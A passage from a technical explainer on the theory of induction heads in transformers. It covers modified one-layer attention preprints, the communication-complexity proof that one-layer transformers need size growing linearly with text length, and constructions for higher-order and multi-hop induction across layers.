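| $q_i \cdot k_j$ | $(1+\gamma)^2$ | 25 | current token with source |
| $q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$ | $-\gamma(1+\gamma)$ | −20 | current token with token before source |
| $q_{i-1} \cdot k_j$ | $-\gamma(1+\gamma)$ | −20 | token before current with source |
| $q_{i-1} \cdot k_{j-1}$ | $\gamma^2$ | 16 | token before current with token before source |

Induction depends on $q_i \cdot k_{j-1}$, which has a negative coefficient. Suppose the query and key matrices give equal tokens a dot product of 1 and all other pairs 0. In A B C D A, the earlier A then scores 25 and B scores −20, so the head puts almost no attention on B, the token it should copy. Training can fix this by making the dot product of equal tokens −1, which gives B a score of 20 and the earlier A a score of −25.

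Maitra instead attributes induction to $q_{i-1} \cdot k_{j-1}$, which is large when the token before the source matches the token before the current position. In D A B C D A, this term is large at the earlier A, because D comes before both As. But the head has to attend to B, and attending to A copies A because the values are unshifted. In A B C D A, the term doesn't help because no earlier A follows a D, though the correct answer is still B. The proof also begins with a formula that changes only the query, and neither of its terms involves the token before the source.

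Changing the queries as well as the keys creates another problem. With the sign reversed, D at position 4 in A B C D A also scores 20, because it matches the token before the current one. The position before the current one has this match in any text, so the head needs position information or some other adjustment to break the tie with B.

Other parts of the preprint also give reason for caution. In a separate test of one-layer induction, a model with 4 million parameters scores 98.7 per cent with momentum and 12.4 per cent without it, so both scores depend heavily on the setup. For language modelling, Maitra compares a 125-million-parameter momentum model with an ordinary 350-million-parameter model. The momentum model's loss is slightly higher, 2.20 against 2.14, but the comparison can't show how much momentum contributed because it doesn't include an ordinary model with 125 million parameters.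 At least three references have preprint numbers ending in five zeros, which look like placeholders.

### Phase Space Attention

A preprint from September, by Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Space Attention*, uses the same change to queries and keys and includes a more useful experiment. It compares four variants of a one-layer model on the same induction task:

| Where the preceding token enters | Best accuracy |
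|---|---|
| Queries only | 0.033 |
| Keys only | 0.949 |
| Both, with different strengths | 0.875 |
| Both, with the same strength | 0.811 |

Chance is 0.071. The scores come from three random seeds, and each is the best over a range of $\gamma$ values, so they are all somewhat optimistic. But the same selection rule applied to every variant, and the gap between the query and key variants is far too large to be explained by selection.

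The 2021 argument predicts this pattern. Adding the preceding token to the query gives the head more information about the current position, but none about what came before each source. Adding it to the keys lets the head compare the current token with the token before each source. The keys-only score contains no $q_{i-1} \cdot k_{j-1}$ term, so that term, which Maitra considered decisive in February, can't be necessary. The keys-only variant also avoids the tie between B and the position before the current one, which may be why it did best. Maitra and colleagues recommend it to anyone whose goal is one-layer induction accuracy, but they prefer the symmetric version for its mathematical properties.

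The keys-only variant uses the formula for Olsson and colleagues' 2022 smeared keys with $s = 1 + \gamma$, which gives the keys $(1+\gamma)k_j - \gamma k_{j-1}$. Olsson and colleagues kept $s$ between 0 and 1, but here it is above 1, so the preceding key has a negative weight. Xu and colleagues' coefficients already allowed such values.

Evidence for a wider benefit is mixed. In a 91-million-parameter model, induction formed in all three runs at $\gamma = 0.8$, after 717 steps on average. Without the change, it formed in two of three runs, after 2,700 steps. Maitra and colleagues call this "single-layer induction", but the model has twelve layers and could also have used an ordinary two-layer circuit. On a smaller task with randomized distances, $\gamma = 0$ was the best setting at every depth they tested, and the unchanged model reached 0.99 accuracy within 500 steps. They acknowledge that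 they haven't demonstrated a gain at language-model scale.

Maitra and colleagues claim in their preprint to "circumvent" Sanford and colleagues' theorem. They explain that their model falls outside the theorem's assumptions, so the bound still holds for ordinary one-layer transformers.

### Whether these are still one-layer models

All the altered models that passed a one-layer test have a single attention layer, but they move information between positions twice. The shift or convolution first moves each token's identity to the next position, and attention then uses it.

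With smeared keys, the comparison with a second layer is exact. Imagine a first layer with one head that always attends to the previous position and adds $(1-s)/s$ times the vector it finds there. The vector at position $j$ becomes

$$y_j = x_j + \frac{1-s}{s}\,x_{j-1}$$

Computing a key from $y_j$ and multiplying it by $s$ gives the smeared key, $s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$. A one-layer model with smeared keys is therefore equivalent to a two-layer model whose first layer contains only this fixed previous-token head, and in which only the second layer's keys use the head's output.

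This fixed step is much weaker than a full attention layer because it always reads from the same distance, whatever the tokens are, whereas an attention head can search the whole text for a match. It also takes much less computation. Xu and colleagues' mixing takes work proportional to the length of the text, while comparing every query with every key takes work proportional to the square of that length. A shift can replace a previous-token head, but not a first-layer head that has to search for a matching token. For example, it couldn't do the first step of the pointer-arithmetic version of an induction head, which is to search for the earlier A.

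An unmodified attention layer could do the induction match if each position's input were the sum of two embeddings, one for the current token and one for the token before it. The model would have one layer by the usual count, which excludes embeddings. Its heads would still compute each score from one source vector and one destination vector, as in any other one-layer transformer, but the vector at B would already include the information that A came before it.

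## The 2024 proof that a small one-layer transformer cannot solve the task

An ordinary attention head cannot use the token before a source when it chooses where to attend. The solutions with two heads or an MLP still get A B C D A right because they bring enough information about the text to the last position. In August 2024, Sanford and colleagues proved that the amount of information needed grows in proportion to the length of the text. A one-layer transformer that does the induction task exactly must therefore grow with the text.

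They measure size by the product $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. This is roughly the number of bits the attention layer can deliver to one position, since each head produces $m$ numbers of $p$ bits. If a one-layer transformer gives the right answer for every sequence of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

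$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

The $\Omega$ means that the size is at least some fixed positive constant times $n$ once $n$ is large. The task uses only three symbols, so the difficulty can't come from telling many tokens apart.

### The INDEX problem

The proof uses a problem called INDEX from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange when each has only part of an input. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \ldots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit $f_{i^*}$. Alice may send Bob one message, but Bob cannot send her anything.

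If Bob could tell Alice his number, he would need about $\log_2 k$ bits, and she could reply with one bit. Since he can't, her message has to work for every number he might have, and she can do no better than sending the whole string.

When $k = 4$, Alice has one of 16 possible strings, but a three-bit message can take only eight values. She must therefore send the same message for at least two strings, say 1001 and 1011. These differ in the third bit. If Bob wants that bit, he gives the same answer for both strings because he receives the same message, so he is wrong for one of them. The same argument works for any $k$, because with fewer than $k$ bits there are fewer messages than strings.

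### From a transformer to a message

Suppose a one-layer transformer solves the induction task for the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice and Bob each have a copy of it. They consider a sequence of length $n = 2k+1$ in which Bob's markers alternate with Alice's bits:

$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \ldots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

Bob sets the marker $e_i$ to ? if $i = i^*$ and to 0 otherwise. The last token is always ?, and its only earlier occurrence comes directly before $f_{i^*}$. The correct answer at the last position is therefore the bit Bob wants. If Alice has 1001 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is:

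| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0 | 1 | ? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ? |
| Who knows it | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | Bob | Alice | both |

Neither Alice nor Bob can run the model alone, because each knows only part of the sequence. But a first-layer head computes each score and value from the source and the destination, and the destination is always a ? at position 9. Alice can therefore compute the scores and values for her four positions, and Bob can compute them for the rest.

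Write $w_j$ for the exponential of the score at position $j$ and $v_j$ for the value there. The head's output at the last position is

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}, \qquad A = \sum_{j\ \text{even}} w_j v_j, \qquad Z_A = \sum_{j\ \text{even}} w_j$$

with $B$ and $Z_B$ as the same sums over the odd positions. Alice sends $r = A/Z_A$, which is a vector of $m$ numbers, and the single number $z = \ln Z_A$. Bob then computes

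$$Y = \frac{r e^{z} + B}{e^{z} + Z_B}$$

He does this for every head, adds the results to the vector for the last token, and runs the rest of the model, which outputs $f_{i^*}$.

Alice sends an average and a logarithm because $A$ and $Z_A$ themselves can be enormous. An average of values can't exceed the largest of them, and the logarithm of a huge number is still manageable. She also has to round. Sanford and colleagues define $p$ bits of precision to mean that rounding the embeddings, queries, keys, values and head outputs to $p$ bits doesn't change the model's answers. They show that if Alice rounds her numbers to within $2^{-3p}$, Bob's result is off by at most

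$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2^p + 1\right) 2^{-3p} \le 2^{-p}$$

which the model tolerates by assumption.

For $h$ heads, Alice sends $h(m+1)$ numbers, each with a fixed multiple of $p$ bits. The total is at most $C\,hmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Since the message lets Bob solve INDEX, it must contain at least $k$ bits, so

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

Sanford and colleagues do not specify $C$. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (Hampe, Strobl and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound of $3hmp$ bits on Alice's message, which corresponds to $C = 3$.

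### Four bits through one head

A small example shows how a head can encode Alice's string. Let the weights $w_j$ be 8, 4, 2 and 1 at positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, and 1 at each of the five odd positions, whatever the tokens are. The first coordinate of the value at Alice's positions is +1 if the token is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and at Bob's positions it is 0.

For the string 1001, Alice gets $A = 8 - 4 - 2 + 1 = 3$ and $Z_A = 15$. She sends $r = 0.2$ and $z = \ln 15 \approx 2.71$. Bob's part is $B = 0$ and $Z_B = 5$, so he computes $3/20 = 0.15$, as the model would.

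The 16 possible strings give 16 different values of $A$, the odd numbers from −15 to 15, so one coordinate is enough to recover all four bits. Here $A = 3$, and $(3 + 15)/2 = 9$, which is 1001 in binary. A second coordinate can indicate which bit to return. If an earlier ? in the $i$-th marker slot has the value $i$ in this coordinate, the result is $2/20 = 0.1$. A final function multiplies both coordinates by 20 to get 3 and 2, decodes the string and returns its second bit, 0.

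So one head with two coordinates can do this version of the task for $k = 4$. Each additional bit would double the number of distinct values the first coordinate needs. The precision $p$ therefore grows by one bit for each bit Alice has, and $hmp$ grows in proportion to the length of the text even though $h$ and $m$ stay the same.

*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that a bound on the product, like this one, cannot establish that a given number of heads is too few regardless of dimension and precision. The earlier proof establishes this for a single head, but only with a linear readout.

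### Which models the theorem covers

The sums can be split whenever each score and value depends on only one source and one destination. Sanford and colleagues therefore allow queries, keys and values to be any functions of the token and its position, whereas a real transformer computes them with matrices. They also allow any position encoding whose effect fits within $p$ bits. The model may apply any function after attention, so the bound holds for an MLP of any size.

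The proof uses only the answer at the last position, so the same lower bound on size applies to a model that has to answer only there. It also uses only sequences in which ? has occurred exactly once before. The bound therefore also holds for a rule that picks the first token to follow ? or the most frequent one, since these rules all give the same answer on such sequences.

The theorem doesn't cover smeared keys, because they would mix Bob's marker $e_i$ into the key at the position of $f_i$, and Alice couldn't compute her scores without knowing $e_i$. A second attention layer causes the same difficulty, because the first layer has already moved information between Alice's and Bob's positions. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows that no argument of this simple kind can work for two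 layers, and *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) uses a more elaborate communication protocol for deeper models.

### Why the bound has to include precision

In the four-bit example, a single number stored the whole string. With unlimited precision, a single number could store a text of any length. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, notes that one softmax layer could then compute a binary representation of the whole input, and a large enough MLP could compute any function from it. A lower bound must therefore limit either the precision or the computation after attention.

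Sanford and colleagues limit the precision, but Kozachinskiy allows infinite precision and limits the MLP instead. He proves that for two other tasks, a one-layer transformer needs an embedding dimension or MLP size that grows at least as fast as some power of $n$. One of these tasks is function composition, in which the input lists $\phi(1), \ldots, \phi(n)$ and the model must compute $\phi(\phi(1))$.

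His argument carries over to the induction task. We can treat the model's last output as a classifier that takes Bob's marker position as input and returns 0 or 1, with Alice's bits as its parameters. By choosing her bits, Alice can produce any of the $2^k$ labelings of the $k$ possible marker positions, so this family of classifiers has a VC dimension of at least $k$. But Alice's bits affect the output only through her softmax sums, which are just a few numbers if the vectors are short. A small MLP applied to so few numbers can't produce a family with such a large VC dimension.

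Unlimited precision thus doesn't let a one-layer transformer do the task cheaply. It moves the cost from the attention layer to the MLP.

### Models that make errors or write intermediate tokens

The theorem applies to a model that is right on every sequence. A model that makes some errors can be smaller, although on random sequences of this format it can't be much smaller. Suppose Alice's bits and Bob's number are uniformly random and the model is wrong with probability $\delta$. An entropy calculation then shows that Alice must still send at least

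$$k\,\big(1 - H(\delta)\big), \qquad H(\delta) = -\delta\log_2\delta - (1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta)$$

bits. A shorter message would leave more uncertainty about her string than an error rate of $\delta$ allows. For 90 per cent accuracy, $H(0.1)$ is about 0.47, so the model needs at least 53 per cent of the size that the bound requires for perfect accuracy. The minimum still grows linearly.

Ordinary text is far less random. A one-layer model may predict many repeated phrases from common word pairs and skip-trigrams, without tracking what followed each token, and the theorem does not limit how often it will succeed. Average-case bounds exist for related problems. According to Sanford and colleagues, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves one for function composition.

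The theorem also covers only a single pass through the model, in which the token after the text is the answer. In the sequence above, a model that may write other tokens before the answer could first find the earlier ? at position 3 and write a token that means "position 4". On the next pass, this token is the destination, and the model can use its query to look up position 4. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that one layer can look up a position named in this way with a width and precision that grow only with $\log n$.

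The proof no longer works here because the new token depends on Bob's marker, which Alice doesn't know. She can't compute her scores until Bob tells her the marker, and INDEX is easy once Bob can send messages to Alice.

### How long a text has to be

The bound is asymptotic, so it helps to put numbers into it. The following is a calculation from the theorem rather than a published result. Take a layer with 12 heads and 768 dimensions, like those in the small models of 2021 and 2022, and assume 16 bits of precision. Then

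$$hmp = 12 \times 768 \times 16 = 147{,}456$$

Even with $C = 1$, the bound rules out such a model only if $(n-1)/2$ is greater than 147,456, which requires an input of more than about 295,000 tokens. With $C = 3$, the threshold is about 885,000 tokens.

With $C = 1$, a text of 512 tokens would require an $hmp$ of only about 256, and this layer has more than 500 times as much. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself explain why trained one-layer models fail at 512 tokens. Either they can't represent a solution for reasons the theorem doesn't cover, such as a small MLP, or training doesn't find one.

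Bhattamishra and colleagues likewise warn that their bounds apply only to very long sequences when the model uses double precision. In one of their experiments, one-layer transformers had to recognise correctly nested strings with two types of bracket and a depth of at most two. Models with a width of 256 were nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled on longer strings, up to 400. However, the bound at length 400 requires a width of only about 4 for one head and 32 bits of precision.

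Hampe and colleagues saw failures on much shorter inputs. They trained one-layer transformers with a single head on dictionary lookup, which is closely related to the induction task. The input is a list of alternating key and value tokens followed by one of the keys, and the model has to return that key's value. With ten pairs from a vocabulary of 20 tokens, accuracy rose from 13.6 per cent in the narrowest models to 21.7 per cent in the widest. If the values are uniformly random, always answering with the most frequent value in the list would score about 21.8 per cent, so the widest models may not have learned lookup at all.

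Even a small model exceeds the size bound for this task. Ten values from 20 tokens contain about 43 bits, so with $C = 3$ the model needs an $hmp$ of at least 15. A width of 4 at 32 bits gives 128. The training results are consistent with the theory, as Hampe and colleagues say, but the theory doesn't predict a failure on a list this short. Their MLP was only as wide as the embedding, while the theorem allows any function in its place.

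### Larger vocabularies

With three symbols, each of Alice's tokens holds only one bit. If she may choose from a vocabulary of $q$ tokens, each holds $\log_2 q$ bits, and the same argument gives

$$hmp \ge \frac{k \log_2 q}{C}$$

Hampe and colleagues prove a version of this for dictionary lookup. If the vocabulary has $N$ tokens and the list contains every token once as a key, there are $N^N$ possible lists of values. Alice must send at least $N \log_2 N$ bits to distinguish them, so a one-layer transformer needs

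$$hmp \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\, N \log_2 N$$

For a language model with 50,000 tokens, each value holds about 15.6 bits, which brings the threshold for the 12-head layer down by the same factor. It comes down further if one takes into account that each head in such a model works with values of only 64 numbers. Alice can send the average of these shorter vectors and let Bob multiply it by $W_O$. The calculation then gives:

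| Vocabulary | Numbers Alice sends per head | Threshold with $C=1$ | Threshold with $C=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 768 | 295,000 tokens | 885,000 tokens |
| 50,000 | 768 | 18,900 tokens | 56,700 tokens |
| 50,000 | 64 | 1,600 tokens | 4,700 tokens |

All the thresholds are still above 512 tokens, but both values in the bottom row are below 8,192, the context window of Olsson and colleagues' small models. If 16 bits is a fair estimate of the precision these models could use, their one-layer versions could not do the task exactly over the whole window, however long they trained. The bound doesn't rule out a solution at 500 tokens, the second position used to calculate the in-context learning score.

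### A large one-layer model that solves the task

A one-layer transformer that is large enough can do the task exactly, and in the theorem's model class the construction is simple. Use one head and give every source the same score, so that each gets a weight of $1/n$. Let the value at position $j$ hold a number for the token there in coordinate $j$, and zeros everywhere else. The head's output is then

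$$\frac{1}{n}\big(c(\sigma_1), c(\sigma_2), \ldots, c(\sigma_n)\big)$$

where $c$ assigns a different number to each token. The vector contains the entire text. The final function multiplies it by $n$, finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token and returns the token after it.

This takes $n$ coordinates, each with about $\log_2 n$ bits of precision because the factor $1/n$ makes the numbers small. The size is therefore proportional to $n \log n$. Storing about $\log n$ tokens in each coordinate, as in the four-bit example, removes the factor of $\log n$. For a fixed alphabet, linear growth is thus both necessary and sufficient, so no one can improve the theorem by more than a constant factor.

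The construction needs values that depend jointly on token and position. In a standard transformer, the embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, and a value matrix can't turn this sum into a vector that stores the token in a coordinate set by the position. Hampe and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the position in the value and the token in the attention weight. Each position has its own coordinate, and a token with number $r$ gets an attention score of $\ln r$, so its weight is proportional to $r$.

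If A, B, C and D have the numbers 1 to 4, the head writes these vectors at the last position:

| Sequence | Coordinates 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| A B C D A | 1/11, 2/11, 3/11, 4/11, 1/11 |
| C B A D A | 3/11, 2/11, 1/11, 4/11, 1/11 |

The current token is known to be A, which has the number 1, so the last coordinate gives the common denominator. The model can then recover every token. For a vocabulary of $N$ tokens, this construction uses one head, $2N+2$ dimensions and $O(\log N)$ bits. Its size is at most a constant times $N \log N$, which matches the lower bound for dictionary lookup up to a constant factor.

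Neither construction contains an induction head. In Hampe and colleagues' version, B gets 2/11 of the attention in both sequences, although it is the answer only in the first. The lookup happens after attention, in a constant number of feedforward layers whose parameter count grows as a power of $N$. The theorem's measure of size does not count these parameters, and the single MLP of an ordinary layer may be far too small to perform the same lookup.

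### The two-layer solution and an easy misreading

Sanford and colleagues note that a two-layer transformer can solve the induction task with a constant number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and $O(\log n)$ bits, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. Hampe and colleagues give an explicit two-layer construction for dictionary lookup with one head per layer and seven dimensions.

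Any vocabulary can fit into two dimensions if the tokens are placed on a circle. Token $j$ of $N$ becomes the pair $(\cos 2\pi j/N,\ \sin 2\pi j/N)$. Equal tokens have a dot product of 1, and neighbours on the circle have a dot product of $\cos(2\pi/N)$. With 1,000 tokens, these values differ by about 0.00002, so the model needs around 16 bits of precision to distinguish them. With a million tokens, it needs around 36. Each doubling of the vocabulary requires only two more bits.

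The first layer combines each value with its key at the same position, and the second compares the keys with the last token. For simplicity, the proof of this construction uses hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring positions. Softmax comes close to this only when the scores are multiplied by a large factor. In tests of the matching step alone, with 100 pairs from 1,000 tokens, softmax reached 100 per cent accuracy once the factor was large enough.

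Sanford and colleagues write in their abstract that a one-layer transformer must be "exponentially larger than the size sufficient for a two-layer transformer". "Exponentially" here compares $n$, the length of the text, with $\log n$, since $n = 2^{\log_2 n}$. Yang and colleagues correctly state the theorem as a requirement that size grow linearly with the length of the text, though the abstract is easy to misread as saying that it must grow exponentially.

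The difference between the two readings is enormous. Leaving out constant factors, the sizes would be:

| Length of text | Two layers, $\log_2 n$ | One layer, $(n-1)/2$ | Misread bound, $2^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 10 | 500 | about $10^{301}$ |
| 1,000,001 | 20 | 500,000 | about $10^{301{,}030}$ |

The construction with uniform attention does the task for a thousand tokens with one head and about a thousand coordinates. If the misread bound were true, any one-layer model that did this would be too large for a physical computer to hold.

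## Longer patterns, longer chains of lookups, and how many layers they need

An induction head needs a second attention layer because the first has to record each token's predecessor. Whether a harder version of the induction task needs more layers depends on how it is harder. Two layers are still enough if the head has to match the last ten tokens instead of the last one. More layers become useful when each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, although a model can sometimes avoid needing them by writing its intermediate results into the text.

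### Matching several tokens at once

Suppose the manual mentions a "main Kestrel pump" and later a "spare Kestrel valve", and then "main Kestrel" comes up again. A head that matches only "Kestrel" finds both "pump" and "valve", while one that matches "main Kestrel" finds only "pump".

*What One Cannot, Two Can* defines an induction head of order $k$ as one that attends most strongly to exactly those positions whose $k$ preceding tokens are the same as the last $k$ tokens of the text. If the head divides its attention equally among these positions and copies the tokens there, token $s$ gets the weight

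$$\hat{\pi}(s) = \frac{\text{times the last } k \text{ tokens were followed by } s \text{ earlier}}{\text{times they were followed by any token}}$$

Researchers often test this on Markov chains of order $k$, which are random sequences where the probability of each token depends only on the $k$ tokens before it. They draw new probabilities for every sequence, so a model can't memorise them and has to estimate them from the sequence itself.

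Two layers can do this simply with $k$ heads in the first layer, one for each distance from 1 to $k$. Each head copies the token at its distance into a separate part of the residual stream. The second-layer head compares all the parts and adds up the matches. *What One Cannot, Two Can* credits a two-layer construction with $k$ heads to Nichani and colleagues (2024).

Wang and colleagues proved that a number of heads proportional to $k$ is enough for good accuracy, without an MLP. In their position encoding, a head's attention decreases steadily with distance, so one head can isolate the previous token but not the one before it. Two heads can isolate that earlier token if one output is subtracted from the other. Suppose the first head puts all its weight on the previous token, and the second puts 99 per cent there, 0.99 per cent two tokens back and 0.0099 per cent three tokens back. Subtracting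 0.99 times the first output from the second and multiplying by 101 gives the token two places back, with an error of about 1 per cent. Each further distance needs another head.

Rajaraman and colleagues (2024) showed that three layers with one head each are enough for any $k$. In August 2025, *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduced this to two layers, still with one head each.

### How one vector can hold k tokens in order

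Both single-head constructions store the last $k$ tokens as a weighted average in which each step back in the text triples the weight. For $k = 3$, the previous token gets 1/13, the one before it 3/13 and the one before that 9/13. The vector has one coordinate per vocabulary token:

| Three preceding tokens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | 9/13 | 3/13 | 1/13 |
| C B A | 1/13 | 3/13 | 9/13 |
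| A B A | 10/13 | 3/13 | 0 |
| A A A | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weights are powers of three, so each token's numerator shows where that token occurred. A numerator of 10 can only be 9 + 1, so A occurred in the first and last of the three places.

This vector, written $v_n$ at position $n$, serves as the key. The query $u_n$ uses the same weights one position later, with 1/13 for the current token, 3/13 for the previous one and 9/13 for the one before that. If the last three tokens of the text match the three before position $n$, the query at the end equals the key at $n$.

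A plain dot product wouldn't reliably find such a match. If the text ends in A B C, the query has a dot product of 91/169, or 0.54, with the key after an earlier A B C, but 0.69 with the key after A A A. Layer normalisation solves this by scaling both vectors to length 1. The scores then become 1 and 0.94, and only an exact match can score 1.

Rajaraman and colleagues compute $u$ in the first layer and $v$ in the second, and compare them in the third. Neither vector depends on the other, so two heads in the same layer can compute them in parallel, which already brings the depth down to two. To remove the extra head as well, *What One Cannot, Two Can* has the MLP after the first layer work out $u_n$ from $v_n$. For $k = 3$:

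$$u_n = 3 v_n + \tfrac{1}{13}\, e_{x_n} - \tfrac{27}{13}\, e_{x_{n-3}}$$

Here $e_{x_n}$ is the one-hot vector of the token at position $n$. Tripling $v_n$ moves every token one step back in the weighting. The second term adds the current token, which is still in the residual stream, and the third term removes the oldest token.

To remove the oldest token, the MLP must first identify it from $v_n$, which mixes all three. The oldest token always has more than two thirds of the weight, and the others together have less than one third. So if the MLP has one neuron per vocabulary token, each with a threshold of one half, only the oldest token's neuron will respond. If the weights were powers of two instead, the oldest token's share would approach one half as $k$ grows, and the gap between its share and the others' combined share would almost disappear. Earlier constructions relied mostly on attention,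 but this one needs the MLP.

### What the single head costs

The construction uses fewer heads but needs high precision. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a constant multiple of $\log T + k$ bits per parameter is enough for a text of length $T$, with an error proportional to $1/T$. The precision depends on $k$ because each additional token triples the ratio between the largest and smallest weights.

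The most recent token has the smallest weight, so a position that matches every token except that one scores almost as high as a full match. For three distinct tokens, it scores 90/91, while a full match scores 1. To make the two scores differ by 10, as in the earlier example of a two-layer head, the model has to multiply them by 910. For ten distinct tokens, the factor is about 4.4 billion.

The vectors are also long. With a vocabulary of $S$ tokens, each has $6S + 3$ numbers, or 300,003 for a vocabulary of 50,000. The result therefore shows how few layers and heads can be enough, but not that a small model can match long patterns.

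Training can find a similar solution for short patterns. In a two-layer, single-head model trained on Markov chains of order 3, first-layer attention increased over the three previous tokens and dropped to zero beyond them, as in the construction. The paper's proof that gradient descent finds an induction head covers only $k = 1$ and a reduced model whose other parts already work almost ideally.

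### Feeding each answer into the next lookup

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, chain induction lookups together in the $k$-hop task. Each lookup is a hop to the position that holds its answer, and the next lookup starts from there. The model has to output the token it reaches after $k$ hops.

Their example is the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is the a at position 12. The previous a is at position 6, so the first hop leads to position 7, which holds b. The most recent b before position 7 is at position 4, so the second hop leads to position 5, which holds the 2-hop answer, c. The b at position 9 doesn't count because the second lookup starts from position 7.

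Taking one hop per layer would need a number of layers proportional to $k$. But an attention layer works on all positions at once, so every position can find its own next hop before any other position needs it. The table shows where one, two and four hops lead from each position, with a dash where the chain breaks off:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
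| Token | b | a | e | b | c | a | b | e | b | d | e | a |
| One hop | – | – | – | 2 | – | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | – | 9 | 7 |
| Two hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 4 | – | 8 | 5 |
| Four hops | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – |

An ordinary two-layer induction circuit can fill in the one-hop row if it copies positions as well as tokens. In the third layer, each position attends to the position in its one-hop entry and copies the one-hop entry stored there, which gives the two-hop row. The fourth layer does the same with the two-hop row, which gives the four-hop row. For example, two hops from position 11 lead to position 8, and two more lead to position 2, so the four-hop entry for position 11 is position 2, which holds an a.

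Each layer doubles the length of the jump. Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for any number of hops $k$, with one head per layer and an embedding dimension that doesn't grow with the length of the text. Two layers are therefore enough for one hop, three for two hops and six for sixteen.

They also trained models with two to six layers on texts of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, with $k$ from 0 to 16. The four-layer model did well up to $k = 4$, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16. The theorem would allow five layers to reach 15, so the shallower models did less than their depth permits. But the largest $k$ that a model handled well roughly doubled with each added layer, and the attention patterns closely matched intermediate jumps like those in the table.

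### Whether fewer layers could do it

The matching lower bound depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computation, called the "one-versus-two cycle" conjecture. It concerns a group of computers, each with too little memory for the whole input. In each round, every computer calculates on its own and then exchanges messages with the others. The input is a list of links that form either one ring of $N$ points or two rings of $N/2$ points each, and the computers must determine which. The conjecture is that this takes a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$.

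Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate each transformer layer in a constant number of rounds, provided the layer is much narrower than the text is long. A narrow transformer that did $k$ hops in far fewer than $\log k$ layers would therefore let these computers tell the rings apart faster than the conjecture allows. Computer scientists widely believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The bound also concerns chains whose length grows as a power of the text length, so it doesn't give an exact minimum for two or three hops.

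For a single layer without an MLP, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* proves a limit that needs no conjecture: $k$ heads can't solve the $(k+1)$-hop task. The proof turns a parity problem, where the model has to say whether the number of ones among $k+1$ bits is odd, into a chain of hops. For two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$, the sequence is

$$\text{a}\;\; x_0\;\; \text{b}\;\; (1-x_0)\;\; ?\;\; y\;\; ?$$

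where $y$ is a if $x_1 = 0$ and b if $x_1 = 1$. The first hop from the last token leads to $y$. The second leads to $x_0$ if $y$ is a and to its opposite if $y$ is b. The answer is 1 exactly when one of the two bits is 1, so a head that could do two hops could also compute parity. The four cases form the same pattern as the four sequences that defeated a single head in Derivation 2.

The doubling trick depends on attention comparing many pairs of positions at once. A recurrent network can't use it, because it reads the text from left to right and carries a fixed-size memory. Sanford and colleagues proved that such a network needs either at least $k$ layers or a memory that grows at least as fast as $N/k^6$ for a text of $N$ tokens. *Fast attention mechanisms* shows that an approximate form of attention that uses less computation can keep the logarithmic depth.

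### Function composition

The second lookup in a chain is hard for one layer because the last token doesn't yet contain what the model has to look for. Function composition is a task that isolates this difficulty. The input lists the values of two functions $f$ and $g$ on the numbers from 1 to $n$, followed by a number $i$, and the model has to output $g(f(i))$. *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year a certain singer was born. The model has to find the birth year before it can look up the winner.

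Peng and colleagues proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* that a small one-layer transformer can't do this. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives their bound as $\Omega(n \log n)$. The INDEX argument suggests the same bound. If Alice has the table for $g$ and Bob has $f$ and $i$, Bob could need any of her $n$ entries, each holding $\log_2 n$ bits.

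Whether one small layer is enough for a single lookup can depend on the order of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues gave models a list of $n$ bits and the position of one of them, and asked for that bit. If the position comes last, one attention layer can do this with a fixed number of parameters. If the position comes first, followed by the bits and an end marker, one layer needs a number of parameters that grows as a power of $n$, even with unlimited precision, while two small layers are enough. In their experiments with 64 bits, one-layer transformers failed in every run when the position came first.

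### A bound for any fixed number of layers

Chen, Peng and Wu proved a lower bound for deeper models in December 2024, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, without relying on a conjecture. They consider decoder-only transformers, which have a causal mask, like most language models. If such a model has $L$ layers, it can't compose $L$ functions in their task whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

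where $H$ is the number of heads per layer, $d$ the dimension of each head, $p$ the precision in bits and $n$ the length of the text. With $L + 1$ layers, a model whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$ is enough.

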